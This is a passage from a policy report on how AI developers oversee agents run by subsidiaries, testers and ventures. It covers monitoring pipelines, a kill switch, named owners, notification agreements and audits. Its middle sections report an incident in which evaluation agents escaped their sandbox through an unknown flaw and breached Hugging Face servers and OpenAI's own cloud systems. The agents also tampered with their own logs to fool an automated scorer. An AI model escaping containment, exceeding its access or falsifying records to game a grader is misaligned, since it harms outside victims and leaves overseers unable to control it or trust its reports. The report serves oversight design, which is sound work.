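A bank or hospital may object that it hired the subsidiary and never agreed to let the developer's staff read its customers' records. Many clients would refuse access on those grounds. OpenAI offers some clients zero data retention, under which it keeps neither prompts nor responses after processing a request, except for images its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may be impossible in such cases, and suggest that developers be strict about which clients qualify.

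In August 2026 OpenAI previewed a partial solution, Private Safety Processing, and planned to begin introducing it in September. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* (2026), the client's content stays on systems the client controls or, under a planned option, on OpenAI's systems with encryption keys the client controls. Automated software looks for suspicious patterns across related requests that checking each request alone could miss. When it finds one, OpenAI receives a signal naming the type of activity, but its staff cannot see the text. The client can investigate with its own records and choose what to share.

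This would help OpenAI detect problems with a subsidiary's agents sooner without opening the client's files. It would help less with diagnosis, because OpenAI would know that something had happened but might not be able to tell whether a flaw in the model or a badly written instruction had caused it. The system also looks for misuse, which does not include mistakes such as an agent reading the wrong column. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted that OpenAI had given little detail on how it would handle false alarms. The client would have to investigate, which would be easier for a large bank than for a small medical practice.

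Other developers balance confidentiality against safety monitoring differently. Business Standard's *AI firms sharpen privacy pitch as enterprises demand control over data* reports that Anthropic requires 30 days' data retention for certain models so that it can monitor them for safety, while Google allows zero retention for its Gemini services under specific conditions. A client that refuses all retention can therefore lose access to some of Anthropic's models.

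Although confidentiality is a strong reason to limit who reads the logs, it is a much weaker reason not to keep them. A client could store the logs where neither the subsidiary nor the agent can access them, and run the developer's monitoring software on them. It could also agree in advance to show an investigator the relevant parts after an incident.

### What OpenAI monitors

OpenAI has published more detail about its monitoring than a subsidiary's client would usually find in a contract. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 18 November 2026) states that the company monitors its frontier models in most internal and external deployment settings, and in every internal deployment that uses tools. IT之家's Chinese summary, *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, adds that employees can give internally deployed models access to the wider internet, Slack, code and company infrastructure.

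| Activity | Coverage, by OpenAI's account |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning and evaluations with models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra | All |
| Employees' use of Codex | All |
| Other internal deployments that use tools | All, for frontier models |
| Outside customers' use of Astra with tools | All |
| Other external deployments of frontier models | Most, taken together with internal ones |

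The figures for training, evaluations and Codex come from The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, and the figure for customers' use of Astra comes from OpenAI's system card.

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes how OpenAI monitors its agents. Small classifiers first screen a model's internal activity for warning signs. A second model reviews what they flag, plus a random 5% of what they clear, by reading the agent's recent conversations, reasoning and tool use. If it finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened, and serious cases go to people. Frontier training runs and employees' Codex sessions go straight to the second model, at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its notes. OpenAI is moving towards checking these at least every 30 minutes.

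OpenAI tested the system on a simulation of the Hugging Face attack. The Tribune reports that it could have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. That would have been ample time even for a slow decision. But OpenAI ran the test itself, and the system's designers already knew the details of the incident.

In the November statement, internal deployment means use by OpenAI's employees for practical work, and external deployment means making models available to people and organisations more broadly. An engineer at the OpenAI Deployment Company could fit either description, particularly if OpenAI had lent her to the company. Which description applies makes little difference if her agents use Astra with tools through OpenAI's own service, because both kinds of deployment are then fully covered. It matters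 more if they use another frontier model, because OpenAI promises complete coverage of tool use by its employees but not by its customers. It is similarly unclear whether "all evaluations" includes those run on a contracted tester's machines or only those run on OpenAI's.

In the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, extended the safety reviews it conducts before public releases to large internal deployments of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. A review before deployment and monitoring during it protect against different failures, so the two companies' commitments cannot be compared by coverage alone.

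### Stop authority outside the unit

A monitor saves little time if the person who receives its alert must ask the unit to act. If she has the authority to stop the agent herself, she can do so before contacting the unit. Control Room shows how this can work technically. A person or monitoring system sends it a job's ID, Control Room marks the job as terminated, and the software that runs the models rejects further requests with that ID. Raj reports that this takes at most 35 seconds, during which the broker's agent would make about one more change.

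OpenAI put the control where the models run, not in the researchers' own code, because that code is scattered and changes often. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the underlying program may keep running after a halt but gets no more output from the model. The agent therefore stops even if a unit writes its software badly or ignores the order. An ordinary program that the agent had already started might still finish its work, so someone also has to cancel the agent's logins.

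Control Room covers OpenAI's research infrastructure. According to Raj, the company's systems for serving outside users are more centralised and can already take down a deployed model. The developer would want to be able to stop one of a subsidiary's agents without taking the model down for every user, which is another reason to give each agent an identity.

The 35 seconds begin only after someone decides to act. When an OpenAI agent reached the internet on 20 September, a person was reviewing the alarm within 20 minutes, but the run continued for hours. Faster monitors or a faster switch would have saved only a small part of that time. A rule agreed beforehand could have saved most of it by requiring the person on duty to halt the agent first and investigate afterwards if it does something unambiguous, such as leaving a sealed network.

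Such a rule would also produce mistaken halts. Suppose monitors check 10,000 harmless sessions and one dangerous session each day, and wrongly flag 1% of the harmless ones. A central team that halted every flagged session would interrupt about 100 harmless sessions for each dangerous one. If a second check removed 98 of those false alarms, two would remain. Most clients would tolerate that for an agent that writes reports, but they might not if the agent was halfway through a payroll and halting it left some staff unpaid.

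The harm from a mistaken halt depends largely on whether the agent can resume. For ordinary alarms, the central team could pause the agent at a safe point, save its work and call the owner, who knows the client's business better than the team does. The owner should not be able to veto the pause, because authority over it would then no longer lie outside the unit, but she should be able to get a decision on restarting within an hour and appeal to the chief executive after that. CIOL notes that OpenAI has not published how often it uses Control Room or how many false alerts have led to interventions. A developer could more easily persuade its subsidiaries to accept the arrangement if it shared those numbers with them.

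Outages are another drawback. Raj reports that Control Room denies all requests when it is unavailable. This is sensible for experiments that can wait, but an agent that routes ambulances would need a human crew ready to take over, or a backup control with the same powers. In classified work, the person responsible for stopping an agent might lack the clearance to see why she should stop it.

### A named owner

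A named owner is the one person who answers for an agent or group of agents. The unit names her in the register before the agent starts, she accepts in writing, and a deputy covers nights and holidays. She must have the power to change the agent's permissions and to halt it. Before she leaves, her successor signs for the agents. Naming an owner keeps people from assuming that someone else is watching, because she knows that reading the alerts is her job. It also makes it clearer who is accountable after an incident.

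Many organisations lack anyone like this. ITPro's *How the rise of the AI ‘agent boss’ is reshaping accountability* cites a 2025 survey by the software company Asana of 2,025 office workers in the United States and Britain, in which a third did not know whom to contact about an AI problem. In the broker's case, a clerk who did not know could easily spend two hours looking for the right person.

Naming an owner can also set up a scapegoat. If a junior engineer signs for an agent whose permissions her manager chose, she is answerable for harm she could not have prevented. An owner with 500 unrelated agents is little better able to prevent harm. British financial regulators have the longest experience of trying to avoid both problems.

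The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards investigated British banks after the financial crisis and the rigging of interest rates. Its report, *Changing Banking for Good* (2013), found that senior bankers had escaped responsibility by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. The Senior Managers Regime followed in March 2016 and now covers most British financial firms. Regulators must approve the people in a firm's most senior posts, and each of them has a statement of responsibilities. A bank must also keep a map of how these responsibilities and its reporting lines fit together, which should reveal confusion like that over who supervised Leeson. If the firm breaks a rule, regulators can penalise the manager responsible for that area, but only if they prove that she failed to take reasonable steps.

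The regime also requires approval for an executive at a bank's parent company if she has significant influence over how the bank is run, even though the bank doesn't employ her. An AI developer could adapt that rule by listing, for each subsidiary, the people at the parent company who can change what the subsidiary's agents do.

The case of TSB, a British bank, is similar to that of a separate unit running AI agents. In April 2018, TSB moved its customers' data to a new computer platform. SABIS, a technology company owned by TSB's Spanish parent, Banco Sabadell, managed the work. The platform failed, many customers could not use their accounts, and the bank did not return to normal until December. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million in 2022. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620. It found that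 he had not done enough to check that SABIS was ready and had relied too easily on its assurances.

Abarca did not run SABIS, TSB's sister company, but TSB had made him responsible for its outsourced technology, so he could not avoid the penalty by blaming SABIS. Nothing comparable yet applies to an executive who accepts a subsidiary's word that someone is monitoring its agents. The penalty also came five years after the failure, so it can only have helped by making other managers more careful.

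It is hard to tell whether the regime has made managers more careful. In its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), the PRA reported that the great majority of firms it surveyed thought the regime had improved behaviour. But the firms were answering their own regulator, there was no comparison group, and banks had changed in many other ways since the crisis. Regulators have penalised few senior managers under the regime. Firms have complained about paperwork and slow approvals, and in July 2025 the government set out to halve the burden.

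The British experience is good evidence that thousands of companies can assign responsibilities to named people, but it does little to show that this prevents harm. A developer that copied the regime would also lack a regulator with the power to fine its executives. It could instead tie an owner's bonus to prompt reporting and well-kept records. Tying the bonus to a low number of incidents would be a mistake, because it would reward the owner for not finding any.

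### A safety officer in the unit

Owners answer for their agents but also have deadlines. A safety officer works in the unit and has no other duties there. The developer's safety head hires her, writes her appraisal and sets her pay. She attends the unit's design meetings, explains the developer's rules, reviews new permissions, and can pause an agent. Because she sits with the engineers, she can tell them about a rule they don't know before the gap causes trouble, and may hear about odd behaviour that no monitor has flagged.

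A developer needs at least one officer for each unit, and a deputy if the agents work at night. An officer for a security-cleared team must also have a clearance and a need to know. An acquired company with five engineers may not justify the expense of its own officer, and could share one with other units.

Critics of dual reporting would object that the officer confuses the engineers, who now hear from both her and the unit's head. This is a reasonable objection where both can give orders about the same thing, but a weaker one if the officer's powers are few and written down. She might be able to pause an agent or refuse a permission, but have no say over what the unit builds or when it delivers. Each person would still have a single manager. The unit's head could appeal to the developer's safety head, and a pause would stand during the appeal.

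The arrangement more often fails in the opposite way, because the officer's real loyalty is to the unit, as Weiland's seems to have been at JPMorgan. An officer who has spent three years with the same colleagues may come to share their view of the rules even if someone else sets her pay. Moving officers between units every two years would help, but would waste some of what they had learned about each one.

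In a joint venture, the officer also works for one of several shareholders. The other shareholders may suspect that she passes their commercial plans to the developer, and the engineers may keep things from her for the same reason. The partners could agree on a list of what she may report, limited to the agents' behaviour and permissions.

### Who tells whom, and how soon

A written agreement on notification settles beforehand whom each company must call, about what, and by when. It should include:

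- the events that require a call, such as an agent using a login that its register entry does not list
- a telephone number on each side that someone answers at night, and a deputy
- deadlines for the first warning and for later updates
- the few facts the first warning must contain
- which company informs the victims, regulators and the public
- permission to share transcripts and network logs for an investigation

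This addresses misdirected warnings, and the deadlines address warnings that someone delays to gather more facts. In the broker's case, the clerk would call a number on a card, and the person who answered could halt the agent. For a breach of an outside system, the developer and the unit might set deadlines of 15 minutes for the call between them and 24 hours for the first notice to the victim.

Legal deadlines limit how much time the agreement can give the subsidiary to pass on the news. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours. If a court treated the subsidiary's knowledge as the developer's, a subsidiary that took 48 hours to tell the developer would leave it only 24.

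OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September 2026, sets out how the company tracks, investigates and discloses misaligned behaviour by its models. It came with six reports from the previous six months. The framework is voluntary and covers what OpenAI tells others. An agreement with a subsidiary or tester, however, has to require both sides to report, since the unit may need to hear about a flaw in the model as urgently as the developer needs to hear about a breach.

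The agreement costs little to write, though lawyers may take months to agree on it. Short deadlines produce warnings that lack detail and are sometimes wrong, and a victim who receives several false warnings may ignore the next one. It would help to mark the first notice as provisional and require the sender to confirm or withdraw it within a few days. Contact details also go out of date, so each side should call the other's night number every few months to check that the right person answers.

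A tester and its clients could also agree that, once the victims know, the tester may publish the technical cause after a fixed number of days without naming any client that has not yet spoken publicly. This could prevent a delay like the one in Irregular's public statement.

### Conditions on access to the model

The other seven mechanisms need someone to enforce them, and an ordinary chain of command does not reach a separate unit. The developer can partly make up for this by controlling access to the model. It grants access on condition that the unit registers its agents, names their owners, sends its logs, reports incidents and lets people outside the unit halt the agents. The contract states these conditions, and software can check some of them automatically. For example, it can reject requests that lack a valid agent number, and it can warn a unit whose logs stop arriving and then cut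 off its access.

Conditions on model access work whether or not the developer owns the unit, so they are especially useful for testers and for ventures in which the developer holds a small stake. The developer can set stricter conditions for a unit that wants more access, as Anthropic does with its outside testers. It can also vary the conditions by model, allowing an ordinary model on lenient terms but requiring live monitoring for one that can break into computers.

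The threat to cut off a unit is less credible when doing so would hurt the developer or its clients. Cutting off a subsidiary could halt work at 50 companies that had done nothing wrong, and cost the developer the fees they pay. Under the reported terms of the OpenAI Deployment Company, OpenAI might also have to make up a shortfall in investors' returns. A unit that knows this may treat the conditions as a formality. Smaller penalties are easier to use. The developer could first refuse new agents, then slow the existing ones, then move the unit to a less capable model. The unit could also switch to a competitor's model, which gives the developer a reason to keep the conditions reasonable.

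Technical enforcement depends on the developer running the model itself. Once Anthropic has delivered a version of Claude Gov, for example, it can withhold only the next one. If a model will leave the developer's machines, the developer should insist on logs, owners and a working stop button before delivery.

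## How separate units are reviewed

A review checks whether the oversight of a separate unit works in practice. A developer can give a subsidiary's agents a register, named owners and a stop button, and find a year later that the register is out of date, two owners have left and nobody has pressed the button. The reviewer tests whether staff know the rules, whether the people who hold powers can use them, and whether information reaches those who need it.

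Staff who monitor agents look for misbehaviour. A reviewer might instead trace one past alert through the company to see who received it, how long they took to open it, whom they called and when the agent stopped. If nobody opened the alert, the oversight arrangement failed, even if the agent did no harm.

### The three lines

Banks and many other companies divide oversight using the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors last revised in 2020. The first line is the managers and staff who do the work and are responsible for its risks. The second line, risk and compliance staff, sets rules, advises the first line and challenges its decisions. The third line, internal auditors, checks the work of the other two. Internal auditors report to the board, which makes it harder for a chief executive to suppress their findings.

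Jonas Schuett applied the model to AI companies in *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2023). Research and product teams are the operators, and the company adds risk staff and internal auditors. He expected this to expose risks that nobody was covering, make existing safeguards work better, and help the board oversee management. In a later article, *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function*, he argued that auditors could also receive whistleblowers' reports, but might lack the technical knowledge to judge them.

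Schuett acknowledged that there is little evidence on whether the three lines model works. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards thought the model had given banks "a wholly misplaced sense of security", blurred responsibilities, and left risk staff without the standing to challenge traders. JPMorgan had all three lines in place when its London traders ran up their losses. The model is therefore most useful for identifying jobs that nobody is doing.

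Oversight of a separate unit could have gaps in management, risk review or internal audit. The unit's engineers do the same work as other operators, but the executive responsible for their risks may answer to another company's board. The developer's safety staff can advise that executive but can't order a change unless a contract lets them, and a unit with 40 engineers may have no risk staff of its own. The developer's internal auditors get their authority from its board, so they can normally inspect a subsidiary that the board controls. They need a contractual right to inspect a contracted tester or a venture in which the developer holds a small stake. To inspect a security-cleared team, they also need clearances.

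The gap is easy to miss when both companies have all three lines. The tester's auditors might inspect the tester's servers while the developer's auditors inspect the developer's laboratories, without either group comparing the developer's prompt with the tester's network settings. At Irregular, that comparison would have shown that the models had internet access.

### The developers' own reviewing bodies

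OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is a committee of senior staff. Under the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the group reads reports on what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, then recommends what to do next. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the decision. Because management appoints the group and can reject its advice, the group counts as risk staff rather than as an auditor.

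The framework requires these reports mainly when capabilities change. OpenAI has to produce them for a new frontier model, for a much more capable agent (even one that only its own staff use), or after a significant change in how it deploys an existing model. A new subsidiary running an existing model on ordinary terms might not meet any of these conditions, even though new people would be in charge of the agents.

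The Safety and Security Committee has more power. It is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that appoints the directors of OpenAI Group. Delaware's attorney general, who reviewed OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, described the committee as overseeing how OpenAI and the affiliates it controls develop and deploy models. It can require safeguards or halt a release. Its oversight almost certainly covers the Deployment Company, which OpenAI says it controls. It does not cover Irregular or the defence department, although the committee can ask OpenAI's managers what they know about either.

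A committee that meets a few times a year will learn about a subsidiary's agents only if someone reports on them. The committee is also not fully independent of management. After the restructuring, nearly all the Foundation's directors also sat on the Group's board, though the committee's chair did not.

Staff on OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, used to do much of the analysis. In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI denied this and said the leaders responsible for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

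Senior staff in existing teams now handle some of these subjects separately. Constantin at first concluded that no single team still had a complete view of them. If everyone reports to Jain, Jain should have that view, but a subsidiary's engineer with a problem involving both hacking and self-improvement might still have to work out which leader to call.

At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer does some of the work that OpenAI gives to its Safety Advisory Group. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's safety policy, the officer and the chief executive jointly approved model deployments and informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can choose a majority of its directors.

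These arrangements cover the models Anthropic trains, so they apply to a flaw in Claude wherever someone finds it. They apply less easily to a badly managed agent at another company. The Trust's power over Anthropic's services company goes no further than Anthropic's undisclosed votes there. Anthropic's terms for partners that test its unreleased models come from a contract, not from its board's powers.

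### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI has allowed outsiders to examine one incident in detail, the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. The company ran the agents itself, so this was an outside review but not a review of a separate unit.

OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, some of which may be impossible to solve. The agents turned a software storage tool into a message board and used a previously unknown flaw in the tool to reach the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July.

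OpenAI's staff had received warnings. Around the end of May, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and others reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the board, and on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. The attack's peak began two weeks later.

Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, agents gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were responsible for the Hugging Face breach.

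### Two reports on one incident

OpenAI published its report on 26 August. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, published theirs the same day.

| | OpenAI's report | METR and Redwood's report |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked for it | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Length | 37 pages | 91 pages |
| Period | From before the attack until the days after it | 7 to 13 July |
| Evidence | An internal investigation | About 1,300 agent transcripts, conversations with staff and six days on site |
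| Findings about the agents | They behaved worst on very hard tasks with a lot of time, and training had sometimes rewarded misbehaviour | Of about 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked |
| Findings about oversight | Monitoring was inadequate, and staff could have responded earlier | The warnings in May and June fell outside its period |

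The outside researchers found that the agents carried out the attack to trick the scorer into accepting that they had reached their answers legitimately. The agents also tampered with the logs of their own actions for this purpose. This finding corrected a common account in the press, which described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to the exercises. The agents could already produce answers.

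The period that OpenAI chose seriously limited the review. It includes the agents' most dramatic actions but leaves out most of what a review of oversight would examine. The outside researchers could not investigate what the internal team did with its observations in May, why the on-call staff let the evaluation continue on 27 June, or how agents broke into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The public has only OpenAI's account of all three, in which OpenAI admitted that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

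An outside reviewer would want to know what rule the on-call staff followed on 27 June, what they could see, and whether anyone senior learned of their decision. OpenAI should change the rule if it was bad, or ask why staff broke it if it was good. OpenAI also left the prompt its researchers gave the agents out of its report, as Forlini points out. At Irregular, a prompt that wrongly described the test environment contributed to the problem.

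The outside researchers also had little time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three of them worked on site, for two days at first and six in all. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.) The agents had sent about 70,000 messages. To read them all in six days, each researcher would have had to read nearly 3,900 a day, not counting the transcripts.

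They gave much of the reading to AI agents instead, and wrote in their report that these had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' output often missed key details or was wrong. Such errors probably affect the counts of messages and participants less than the explanations of why each agent joined in.

METR said OpenAI set an excellent precedent by sharing the transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning. Without that access, outsiders would have had to rely on what OpenAI and Hugging Face chose to publish.

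### Assessors inside OpenAI

On 12 September, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would give embedded outside evaluators employee-level access, as Anthropic had already promised to do. Embedded evaluators work inside a developer for weeks or months. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research studies whether models scheme against their developers, Transluce investigates how models behave, and Goodfire builds tools for examining models' internal workings.

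| Assessor | What it will examine | Time | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly undermine their developer's control, and whether anyone would detect it | Six people for four months | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error); a test of OpenAI's monitors awaits agreement on its scope | Unknown | Unknown |
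| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests of its models' alignment | Six weeks from early December, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | A report on released models only, with redactions |
| Goodfire | Training runs, by analysing what happens inside the models | Unknown | Findings as the work goes on, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

OpenAI says the assessors get some of the same resources as its own researchers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes a list that includes source code, training data, saved versions of models, monitoring systems and discussions with staff. An assessor could use these to find a failure that no test on a finished model would reveal, such as a reward that trained a model to hide what it was doing.

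OpenAI controls much of Transluce's pilot assessment. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. OpenAI can ask for redactions before publication, and Transluce cannot publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI will provide office space and computing, but Transluce is taking no payment. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions.

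Transluce can take a dispute over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's Safety and Security Committee. The committee will also receive the full findings, unredacted and unedited by management. The public will have to trust the committee to act on any redacted findings.

Apollo Research has negotiated its own safeguards. Under Apollo's terms, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what an employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm a statement. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work essential.

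Critics say this falls well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

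OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It has good reason to vet assessors, because they will handle unreleased models that may be able to break into computers. Security is a weaker reason for limiting which employees can talk to assessors it has already vetted.

OpenAI's pilots give outsiders more access than its earlier arrangements did, but so far they do not meet Altman's pledge. Transluce says its own access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI noted that METR's work will be narrower than METR had proposed. In October METR had wanted access to code and infrastructure close to what an employee studying the same questions would have, and the pilots may still lead to that.

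The restrictions on conversations could matter more than the missing documents. Three former OpenAI safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's investigation criticised the terms, according to thezvi. OpenAI had recently dismissed them, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside safety project. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, current staff may now hesitate to volunteer information that an assessor needs. An engineer might not mention, for example, that a subsidiary's logs stopped arriving in August.

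Assessors can also limit what they publish without any order from the developer. METR reviewed several developers in early 2026 and described its choices in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It objected only to redactions that it considered serious, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly support and that had little bearing on its main conclusions. METR stood by its findings but wanted clearer standards for what assessors and the public should see.

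Anthropic's programme is closer to what both companies promised. In October it gave METR employee-level access with six embedded researchers, according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, a collection of comments from security companies. One contributor, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, doubted that six people could audit such a company. The volume of flagged transcripts supports his doubt. If each researcher read 100 of them per working day and did nothing else, the six would read 3% of the roughly 100,000 that Anthropic's monitors flag each week on one internal platform.

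A small team does better to examine how the monitoring is set up than to repeat it. It can check how the monitors choose what to flag, then follow a few dozen alerts from start to finish. According to thezvi, none of OpenAI's four agreements covers whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments.

The agreements also mostly don't cover separate units. They cover models in training, in tests and in use inside OpenAI. They would cover an agent that the Deployment Company runs at a bank only if OpenAI counted that as internal use. If OpenAI agreed, an assessor inside OpenAI could read OpenAI's side of the correspondence with a contracted tester, but would have no right to inspect the tester's machines. To extend such a review to a separate unit, the developer would need a clause in the unit's contract that admits the assessor on the same terms.

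### Audits by agreement and by law

OpenAI says the assessments also support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the accord with President Donald Trump on 29 September. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A company that adopted all three would have much of what Schuett recommended, with the auditor from outside the company. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

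The audit's effect on separate units will depend on what counts as an internal control. The auditor can ask to see the rules for subsidiaries and testers in operation if the signatory includes them. If the signatory includes only the controls in its own laboratories, the auditor could approve them all without learning that a subsidiary exists.

A statute can take that choice away from the developer. SB 1047, a California bill that was vetoed, would have required developers of the most expensive models to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor would have assessed whether senior staff had the responsibility and authority to ensure that the developer, its employees and its contractors complied. Because contractors were included, the audit would have covered the developer's supervision of a tester like Irregular.

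Illinois' SB 315 also provides for audits of AI developers. The main advantage of a statutory audit over OpenAI's agreements is that the developer can't decline it or end it when the findings become awkward. But if the auditor checks a developer against its own published framework, the audit covers only what the framework covers. A developer could write a framework about its laboratories, pass the audit each year and leave a subsidiary unexamined. Lawmakers could prevent that by requiring the framework to list every company that runs the developer's agents on its behalf.

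### An invented audit of a register

Suppose a developer audits a subsidiary that runs agents for retailers. The subsidiary's register lists 170 agents. The auditor gets the month's computing bills from the developer's finance department, and they show that 200 agents used the model. She matches the two lists by agent number. If all 170 registered agents appear in the bills, the other 30 agents billed, or 15% of the total, are unregistered.

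A reviewer has to match the register's entries to working agents one by one, because comparing totals can hide some of the unregistered agents. Suppose a unit has 200 working agents and 170 entries in the register. Comparing totals would give 30 unregistered agents, or 15%. But if ten of the entries belong to agents that stopped work in the spring, only 160 match, and 40 working agents, or 20%, are unregistered.

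If the auditor had picked agents from the register and checked their paperwork, she would have found an entry for every one and reported a perfect score. A dishonest manager could hide a risky agent by leaving it off the register, and an honest manager would leave out any agent she had forgotten or never knew about. The sample therefore has to come from records that the unit does not control. Even if the auditor could check only 20 agents, a random 20 from the bills would have about a 97% chance of including at least one of the 30 missing from the register.

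Computing bills also miss some agents. Two agents that share a login may appear as one, and an agent that runs on a competitor's model won't appear at all. The auditor can look for the competitor's invoices in the subsidiary's accounts and ask the retailers for a list of logins that have used their systems, since the competitor and the retailers have no reason to make the register look complete.

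In a security-cleared team, the computing bills may be secret, or the government may own the machines. A cleared auditor could match computing use against the register of agents inside the government's classified systems and give the developer only the totals. The developer could learn, for example, that 15% of the agents were unregistered without learning what any of them did.

The percentage doesn't measure how dangerous the missing agents are. Twenty-nine of them might be copies of a program that summarises customer reviews, while the thirtieth can issue refunds. For each one, the auditor needs to know who started it, what it can access, and whether its logs went to the developer's monitors. If the logs arrived and someone read them, the unit has a record-keeping problem, but if they never arrived, the developer has been unable to monitor the 30 agents.

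The reviewer can test the power to stop agents as well as check the records. At two in the morning, with the retailers' agreement, she asks the person on duty to pause five registered agents that are doing nothing urgent, and times each pause. Three might stop within two minutes, while the fourth agent's owner doesn't answer and the fifth agent keeps working because its login is not the one in the register. The test takes an hour, and the developer learns more from it about its stop authority than from a signed statement that the authority exists.

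### When to hold a review

Contractors under the US foreign-ownership rules are reviewed every year. A fixed date ensures that nobody forgets, but separate units can change too fast for a yearly review, which could have missed Manus' entire time at Meta. A developer should therefore also review a unit when certain events happen.

A review is easiest when a unit is created, because the unit has no agents to interrupt and no habits to change. The reviewer can settle the four questions about who controls the unit and its agents, then test the answers before the developer grants access to the model. When a unit buys another company, as the Deployment Company did with Tomoro, the purchase should trigger its own review.

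A change of ownership can disrupt oversight even if the agents stay the same. Contracts may lapse, managers may leave, and the new owner may cut off the connection that carried the logs. The developer may learn of the sale only when it becomes public, unless the contract requires the unit to give notice beforehand. Access to the model could expire 30 days after a sale unless the new owner has signed the same conditions and a reviewer has tested them. An extension should be possible when a sudden halt would harm clients.

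A unit may need a new review when its model changes, even if its owner and staff stay the same. Permissions that were safe for a model that could barely write code may be unsafe for one that can find unknown flaws in software. The developer has to start this review because it can switch the model on its own servers overnight, and the unit may not know. It needn't repeat the full review for every minor update. A model that writes better product descriptions might need only a note in the register, while one that is much better at hacking should prompt a new check of every login.

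Incidents should lead to a review whether or not they caused harm, because a developer that reviews only harmful incidents will miss most of its mistakes and study the rest too late. The 27 June alert at OpenAI would have qualified for review because agents were using an unauthorised channel, even though the staff on duty saw no need to stop the evaluation. Someone uninvolved in that decision could have re-examined it the following week, when there was still time to prevent the attack.

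An incident at one unit can also be a reason to review the others, especially if they share a model, a tester or software. The same applies between companies. Anthropic found its breaches at Irregular only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search its own transcripts.
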